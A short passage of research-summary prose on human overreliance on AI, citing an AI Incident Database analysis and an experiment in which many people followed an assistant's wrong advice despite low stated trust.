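Even accurate estimates would not show how people behave. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) used three language models to search 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database for cases of overreliance. They found that such cases had made up a sustained share of reported incidents over the past decade. These reports are evidence of behaviour, but they are one-sided because hardly anybody files a report when a user ignores good advice.

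In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, 61% of people who talked with the assistant that was wrong four times followed its advice in that conversation. Afterward, the people in this group rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in real life at an average of 2.5 out of 7.
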